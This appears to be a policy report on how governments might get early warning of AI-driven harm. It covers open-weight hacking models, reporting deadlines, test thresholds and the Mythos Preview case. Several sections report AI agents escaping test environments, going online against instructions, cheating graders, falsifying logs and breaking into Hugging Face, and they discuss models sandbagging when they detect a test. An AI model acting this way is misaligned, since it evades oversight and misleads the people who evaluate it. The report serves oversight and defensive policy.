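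Hacking skills are probably harder to filter out than biology knowledge, because a programmer or model that can find and fix a security flaw already knows much of what an attacker needs. Moonshot nevertheless tried to reduce these skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut hacking data before it released the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) called Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch, but noted that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by November 4.

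Because K3.1 Pro's weights are public, an institute can test Moonshot's claim in ways it could not test a closed developer's. It can measure how well the model writes attacks, then train it on hacking data and see how quickly the ability returns. But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July, so attackers can still use the older model, whatever Moonshot removed from the new one.

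### What attackers are doing with open models

The clearest official account of harmful use is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on November 24, 2026. Martin (2026) quotes it at length in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in attacks that used AI since September, and organisations in several sectors were reporting them. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds that direct a model through a break-in. Security professionals originally built such software to test their clients' defences.

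The centre attributed the low cost of these attacks to the wide availability of the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

By AISI's figures, a run of 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At DeepSeek's price, an attacker could make 70 attempts for less than the cost of one with Opus.

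The NCSC's statement is good evidence that attackers use open models, but weak evidence of how much difference the models make. The centre did not publish a count of attacks or say what share used open models. If no developer published weights, some of these attackers would buy from the resellers instead. They would then depend on accounts that a developer could find and close, which would help defenders, but their attacks might still succeed.

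The timing is consistent with open models having played a role, since the weights of Kimi K3 came out in late July and those of GLM-5.3 in August. It is equally consistent with the frameworks having become popular in September. The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability. The attackers searched more thoroughly, worked faster and learned from failures immediately. Such attacks depend more on persistence than on ingenuity, so a model several months behind the best could be good enough.

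### Where could a government still look?

Suppose Heron's developer publishes the weights in June. A criminal group downloads them, removes the safeguards, rents servers in July and breaks into a hospital's network in August. The group leaves traces at several points, but no single trace shows officials everything it did.

Officials could scan the sites where people share models. Some uploaders advertise that they have removed a model's safeguards, so officials could find popular versions of this kind, test them and learn what an unskilled person could obtain with one download. They would not find versions that were never uploaded, such as one a criminal group modified for its own use. If officials asked Hugging Face to take down a dangerous copy, people could still get it from other sites or from anyone who had already saved it.

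Governments have a better chance of observing models run on rented servers. Large open models need a lot of hardware. Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights took up only half a byte, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips, and running the model would take more. Few people own that much equipment, so many users of the largest models have to rent it, and a cloud company can ask who they are.

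The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs that could help with cyberattacks. An identity check might have deterred the group that rented servers for Heron, or at least given the police a name afterwards. The reporting duty would not have applied, because the group was running a finished model rather than training a large one. Customers can avoid the checks by using foreign cloud companies, false papers or stolen accounts. The checks also don't cover people who run smaller models on their own ordinary computers, and those models keep getting better.

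Some customers chose an open model so that nobody could watch them. Verifying customers' identities seems much easier to justify than inspecting what they run.

If the police seize the group's servers, they can try to identify which model the group started from. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so comparing the file with known models can often show that it came from Heron, even if the group renamed it. This could tell officials which published model was doing the most harm. However, the method requires the file, and it fails if the group used Heron's answers to train a different model, because the new model would behave like Heron without sharing its weights.

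Finally, the hospital and its security company can look for the attack itself. The NCSC considers the current frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect, and it could name six of them. If hospitals, banks and companies reported what they saw, officials could learn which frameworks were spreading and warn others what to look for. However, a victim that sees the commands reaching its network usually can't tell which model wrote them. The NCSC also warned that future frameworks might be built for stealth. Officials would then miss the stealthiest attacks first and count fewer attacks even as the problem grew.

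Reports from victims still seem the most useful of these measures because they work regardless of which model the attacker uses or where it runs. However, officials learn from them only after someone has used a model in an attack.

### The case for publishing weights

Open weights give governments and researchers a form of access that no developer can withdraw. This matters more to Australia or Britain than to the United States, where the leading closed developers have their headquarters. Outsiders can also dispute a developer's findings, or each other's. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. CAISI had found that it refused most openly malicious requests. Anyone who doubts either result can download the model and test it. One AISI team's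 safety research depends partly on access to model weights.

Privacy is another strong argument for publishing weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to a foreign company. AISI also points out that the developer can't change or withdraw a model that someone already holds. A customer can therefore keep using the system it tested, an assurance that users of a hosted model don't have.

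Publication also increases competition. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it launched K3 because it had run out of computing power. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot could let other organisations host and adapt the model by publishing its weights. Customers can then choose between hosts, and a country without a leading developer can still have local companies that run a strong model.

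Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, argues that most AI policy depends on a small number of companies controlling access to their models, and that publishing powerful weights removes this control. He also accepts that open models will bring a wide range of benefits, including new businesses. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and competes with open ones, but his description of the policy problem is accurate. Most of the measures governments have discussed for hosted models, such as monitoring customers or withdrawing a dangerous version, require someone to control the model.

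### Does the lag give governments time to prepare?

Supporters of open weights can argue that governments know roughly which abilities open models will gain, because closed models reach them first. Institutes test the closed models when they reach a dangerous ability, and the country then has some months to prepare before anyone can download the same ability. AISI describes this gap as a window for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

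Events in 2026 give this argument some support. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform hacking within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on November 3 that software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting flaws. Defenders had used at least some of the available time to fix flaws.

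But the window lasted only about three months, from the April jump to July, when K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones. Measured by average lag, K3 would still be well behind the closed leaders, but an attacker needs only one success. At a 10% chance per attempt, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, and they would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, which would lower the attacker's odds, but a government that waited for open models to become reliable would still have waited too long.

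Repairing software can also give attackers useful information. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which the open model GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had the few days or weeks between a fix's publication and its installation to prepare for attacks on these flaws, however far GLM-5.3 was behind the best closed model.

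Many organisations don't use the time they have. The NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Another four months' warning may make little difference to a clinic that has put off its updates for three years. Such a clinic is also unlikely to have access to the newest closed models, which often go to selected partners first.

Officials also can't be sure how long the next window will last before open models catch up. On December 1 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that AISI had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the centre told organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to install fixes within hours. If an open model took 93 days from December 1 to catch up, it would arrive in early March 2027. A lag of 177 days would put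 it in late May, and CAISI's figure of eight months would put it in August. A thief who stole either model's weights could eliminate the lag. It would be sensible to prepare for March and not count on a later date.

All of this concerns hacking, where a defender can install a fix in an afternoon. AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag does not apply to other abilities. If a closed model became able to give serious help with a biological weapon, a government might need years to develop vaccines, stockpile equipment and get every company that makes custom DNA to screen its customers, far longer than a lag of four to seven months would allow.

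## Can a warning come before an incident?

Four to seven months' warning is plenty for installing a software fix but not nearly enough for developing a vaccine. Whether a warning comes early enough therefore depends partly on what people have to do with it. Lead time is the time between the moment somebody could first have seen an indicator and the moment harm occurs. For a warning to be useful,

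lead time > time to detect + time to report + time to verify + time to decide + time to act.

A government can shorten the steps on the right, but it usually has little control over the lead time.

### Fourteen days in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about its agents on June 27. The agents got back onto the internet on July 8 and entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. The alert left 11 days to keep them offline and 14 days to prevent the break-in.

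Suppose OpenAI had reported the June alert to a government. The table allows one day to decide and one day to act, because OpenAI needed about a day to block the same test after its July 19 alert. In the first two rows, the notice also takes nine days to reach decision-makers, as OpenAI's email about Medicare did in Australia.

| Route | Government hears | Decision-makers hear | The test stops |
|---|---|---|---|
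| California's 15-day deadline | July 12 | July 21 | July 23 |
| New York's 72-hour deadline | June 30 | July 9 | July 11 |
| Notice within a day to technical staff on duty | June 28 | June 29 | July 1 |

Only the last route stops the test in time. The table overstates what both laws could have done, because New York's was not yet in force and California's would hardly have applied to an alert with no known harm. The timing would not have helped either, since June 27 was a Saturday and OpenAI's second alert came on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend.

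The earlier sign would have left much more time, because an internal team saw agents using the internet against their instructions around May 26, 46 days before the break-in. Even with California's deadline and Australia's handling, the tests would have stopped by June 21. But a reporting deadline doesn't start until somebody understands what happened, and nobody responsible for security understood what the team had seen.

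Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, no government could have kept up. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code on one part of the system to having administrative control across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

### What could officials have done with the June alert?

Officials probably could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the test. No American AI law gave them that power over internal tests, so they would have had to ask.

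Asking OpenAI to pause the test would have been a modest request, since pausing one hacking test delays a company's results by a few days. But OpenAI had the same alert, knew its systems better than any official did, and let the test run. The monitoring tool had detected a port sweep, in which software tries many network connections to find out which ones respond. Agents in a hacking test might do that anyway, so an official might well have agreed with the on-call staff.

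A pause alone would not have been enough. OpenAI paused its tests after the July 5 alert, but the agents were back online the day after it resumed testing.

Officials could have helped more by asking whether anybody at OpenAI had seen agents online before, which might have brought the late-May sighting to the people handling the alert. They could also have asked where the agents had gone. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had twice used exposed Hugging Face access tokens in May, once to create a repository on the site. If warned, Hugging Face could have searched its public pages for other exposed tokens and revoked them. The July attack began with 14 such tokens, which an agent found in a public dataset. Searching for and revoking tokens would have taken very little effort, though it might not have prevented the attack, because the agents also used unknown security flaws and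 might have found other tokens.

### Test results that cross a threshold

Developers set thresholds in advance and promise stronger precautions when a model crosses one. The difficulty in 2026 was agreeing on whether a model had crossed one.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its own research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

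METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. It published the review on November 5, 113 days later, when Anthropic had already released a newer model. An outside review that takes this long is too slow to serve as a warning, though it can still correct the record.

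In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In one exercise, expert teams used the model on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The estimate for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. However, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

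In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the safety documents for each major model, agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know what number would have triggered the threshold. He doubts that this method will catch a sudden jump in the models' abilities in advance, and he expects such a jump when someone eventually finds a way around their remaining weaknesses.

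His doubt seems justified. But a test that detects a sudden step only after it has happened can still give the public months of warning if the developer has not released the model. It gives much less warning about internal use, because employees may already be working with the model.

One proposal is to add warning levels below the final threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that a single final threshold biases the decision, because any missing evidence counts as a reason to say that the model has not crossed it. With intermediate levels, partial evidence would trigger a partial response, and the developer would have to justify doing nothing. Developers would also have to commit to the levels before seeing the results, because thresholds can change, as they did when Anthropic's August report updated those for automated research and novel weapons.

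### Forecasts of what models will be able to do

A reliable forecast could give governments years to prepare. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions in October. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

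Benjamin Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he expected models to score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

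*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that describes an especially rapid rise of AI, overestimated the pace of progress instead. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, a capability predicted for 12 months ahead arrives after about 18 months, so a government that had planned for the scenario would have had its security programme ready about six months early, which is a fairly minor mistake.

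Short-range forecasts have been more accurate, except for hacking, the ability governments most want to track. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most tests but underestimated models' scores on a hacking test by 20 percentage points.

UK AISI had similar trouble with its own trend. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Over a year, ability would grow by a factor of about 2.8 if it doubled every eight months, and about 5.9 if it doubled every 4.7 months. Officials who planned a year ahead using the November estimate would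 have prepared for less than half the growth that the February estimate implied.

Even an accurate forecast of a model's abilities doesn't predict when somebody will use them. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the models' abilities but correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by late 2026.

### Near misses

METR's review of four companies, published on May 19, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents escaped from test environments, gave themselves extra privileges, made up results and tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI's agents did most of these things in July. Anyone in government who read the review carefully therefore had 53 days' notice that such an attack was possible, but no notice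 of which company's agents would carry it out or where.

Officials could have acted on this without knowing more, by asking each company whether its hacking tests could reach the internet and who had the authority to stop them. The American order on testing came two weeks after METR's review, but it dealt with models about to be released.

Rates of misbehaviour would be more informative than a list of cases. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its research model, it found that two kinds of misbehaviour had become more common as the run went on: probing off-limits parts of the computer system, and sharing data with agents that were supposed to work alone. A count of incidents can rise just because people search harder, but that doesn't explain a rising rate within one run when the same monitor measures it throughout. OpenAI calculated these rates only after the attack.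 If it had done so during training, the rise might have been the earliest useful warning.

### Growing internal use

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 measuring how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (summarised in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

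The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's own staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. This is compatible with the lower estimate, because people can finish their own tasks much faster while the company as a whole waits for computing power or decisions.

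METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. A government with confidential access could see this evidence, but it still couldn't link the acceleration figure to a particular danger, because nobody knows how much acceleration tends to come before an incident.

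The remaining indicator, a dangerous ability in a closed model, warns that open models may soon have it too. Here is how all five did in 2026:

| Indicator | Example from 2026 | Warning it gave | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Mythos Preview's hacking tests, April | About 5 months before British officials saw AI-driven attacks rise | Disputes over what counts as crossing a threshold |
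| Forecasts | Predictions of test scores | Months to years | Mostly too slow, especially for hacking |
| Near misses | METR's 44 incidents, May | 53 days before the Hugging Face break-in | No date, company or target |
| Growing internal use | METR's estimate for Anthropic, November | Unknown | No known link to a particular harm |
| Closed models before open ones | A simulated network attack, April and July | About 3 months | No warning about the closed models themselves |

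### Claude Mythos Preview

Governments got a good early warning in April 2026. Anthropic had started using Mythos Preview internally on February 24. On April 7 it announced that it would give the model only to selected organisations, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws.

Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found bugs in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, which would let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities, said that Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands and write the code to exploit them.

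More than 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, got access to the model so that they could repair software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Graham expected other developers to match the model in six to 18 months.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that Anthropic briefed senior US officials, the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American power plants, banks and other essential services, before it announced Mythos. The dates of the briefings do not seem to be public. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety by telephone with the heads of leading technology companies, according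 to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. If officials first heard about the model around then, Anthropic's staff had already been using it for about five weeks.

UK AISI's tests supported the warning. According to a May 2026 summary, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

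Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the bugs Anthropic had presented as a breakthrough. That is a fair objection to Anthropic's example, but detecting one already announced bug is easier than finding thousands of new ones. Fort's result also does not explain the jump in UK AISI's tests.

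US agencies used the warning very differently. Within two weeks, the National Security Agency was using the model and the Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly testing it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that CISA still had no access. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and the administration was proposing to cut its budget by as much as $707 million. Defense One (2026) reported in June that CISA had received full access only about a week earlier, which was almost seven weeks after the announcement at the earliest. Even then, the White House had not given it clear instructions on how to use the model.

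On June 9, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as more capable than any model the company had previously made generally available. The restricted period had lasted 63 days, and CISA was without the restricted model for at least three quarters of it.

Companies also had trouble keeping up. In mid-April, 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). Finding flaws had become much faster, but people still had to write, test and install each patch.

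This warning came early enough to meet the lead-time condition. British officials saw AI-driven attacks rise from September, five months after the announcement, and CISA started slowly but still within that time. How much harm the warning prevented is less clear. The attacks mostly exploited old weaknesses, so either the repairs worked or the feared wave of new flaws was never going to come that soon.

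The case also had two advantages that others may lack. First, Anthropic recognised what it had and chose to tell officials, whereas in September it did not give UK AISI a later restricted model, Mythos 5.1, before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern inside the British government. Second, the main danger in April came from outsiders getting the model, so Anthropic could delay that danger by holding the model back, which doesn't work when the danger comes from the developer's own tests.

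### How many alarms would be real?

Mythos Preview was a strong signal. Most signals are weaker, and an indicator sensitive enough to detect them will also produce false alarms.

Suppose that 1% of weeks come just before a serious incident. An indicator fires in 90% of those weeks, but also in 5% of ordinary ones. These numbers are invented, and the indicator is probably better than any that exists. Over 1,000 weeks it would produce:

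| | Weeks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before a serious incident | 10 | 9 |
| Ordinary | 990 | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 58.5 |

Only 9 of 58.5 alarms are real, or about 15%. The office responsible would get about three alarms a year, and a real one about every two years. An alarm would mean that the chance of an incident had risen from 1% to 15%, which is a good reason to act if the response takes little money or effort. But after the first few alarms, staff could easily conclude that the indicator was useless.

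Whether a response to an alarm is worth its cost depends on the harm it could prevent. If an alarm has a 15% chance of being followed by a $200 million incident, and responding prevents half of that loss on average, then responding saves an expected 0.15 × 0.5 × $200 million, or about $15 million. Telephoning the developer, asking it to pause one test, or sending two engineers to read the logs costs far less. Ordering a leading developer to stop all internal use for two weeks would probably cost far more.

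The small response can also provide the evidence for a larger one. Suppose the engineers' check is as accurate as the indicator and its mistakes are independent of the indicator's. If the check is also positive, the chance of a real incident rises to 77% (8.1 out of about 10.6), which could justify a much larger response. In practice the mistakes may not be independent, since two monitors that read the same logs could miss the same thing. It would therefore be better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as an employee's report and an unexplained jump in computing use.

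The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common incidents are. If 10% of weeks preceded an incident, two thirds of the alarms from the same indicator would be real. OpenAI's published cases suggest that minor incidents may be at least that common, but break-ins on the scale of the one at Hugging Face are probably much rarer. If an official counts both kinds together, the indicator will look accurate but mostly predict minor incidents.

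### Models that recognise a test

Several of these indicators rely on tests, and a model may detect that it is being tested, for example because the set-up is artificial or the task resembles a published test. It might then behave better than it would in actual use, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Either would make it look safer than it is.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger. Both matter because Anthropic's case that its models have no severe hidden aims rests partly on tests of their behaviour.

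Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse. In July, some of OpenAI's agents read the paper and code behind their hacking test online and came to believe that the grader would check how they had found each answer. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they thought a correct answer alone would not count. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the answer, so the extra hacking did not raise their scores. Someone who saw only the scores could not have known how the agents got them.

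Records of ordinary work are a useful check because such work gives a model fewer signs that it is being graded. But models can still falsify these records, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their logs.

### Warnings that people miss or ignore

OpenAI concluded after the attack that the safeguards it uses on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not applied them to the tests.

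A government that waits for the developer to send a warning will be exposed to the same mistakes. It would do better to ask for raw data in a fixed format, such as how many times each week agents accessed the internet without permission. Developers would then have to report the number whether or not they thought it meant anything.

Officials can also waste a warning, as CISA's seven weeks without Mythos Preview showed. One reason is that the people who receive the warning often don't control the budget or permissions needed to act. Another is that the warning may come from a company that benefits from making its product sound powerful. Governments could reduce the delay by agreeing on some responses beforehand. For instance, when a model first completes one of UK AISI's simulated attacks, the agencies that protect hospitals and power plants could automatically get access to it within a week.

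### Prospects for each gap

When AI systems are used inside a developer, governments have a reasonable chance of learning about new abilities in advance. The 42 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement would have been enough for a notice and a short test. Governments have a poor chance of stopping a particular incident, because the useful signals appear in the developer's own systems, sometimes only hours or days before the harm. The developer therefore has to act. Officials can settle in advance which signals require stopping a test and who may restart it, then check that the company follows those rules.

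Changes after release look more manageable when the developer hosts the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in May that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three a month earlier. Quarterly testing might have missed this improvement until July. But a developer can delay an update until someone has tested it and withdraw it if the results are bad, so it partly controls the lead time. Private scaffolds are the exception, because officials will often learn of a new one only when somebody uses it in an attack.

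Governments can often get months of general warning about an ability in published weights, since it usually appears in a closed model first. They will rarely get any warning of a particular attack by someone running a private copy. They also have little time to ask a developer for changes. Test results for Kimi K3, for example, came out four days before the weights were due. After publication, a warning can only help the people who might be attacked, so it needs to reach organizations such as hospitals, and their IT departments in particular, as well as ministries.
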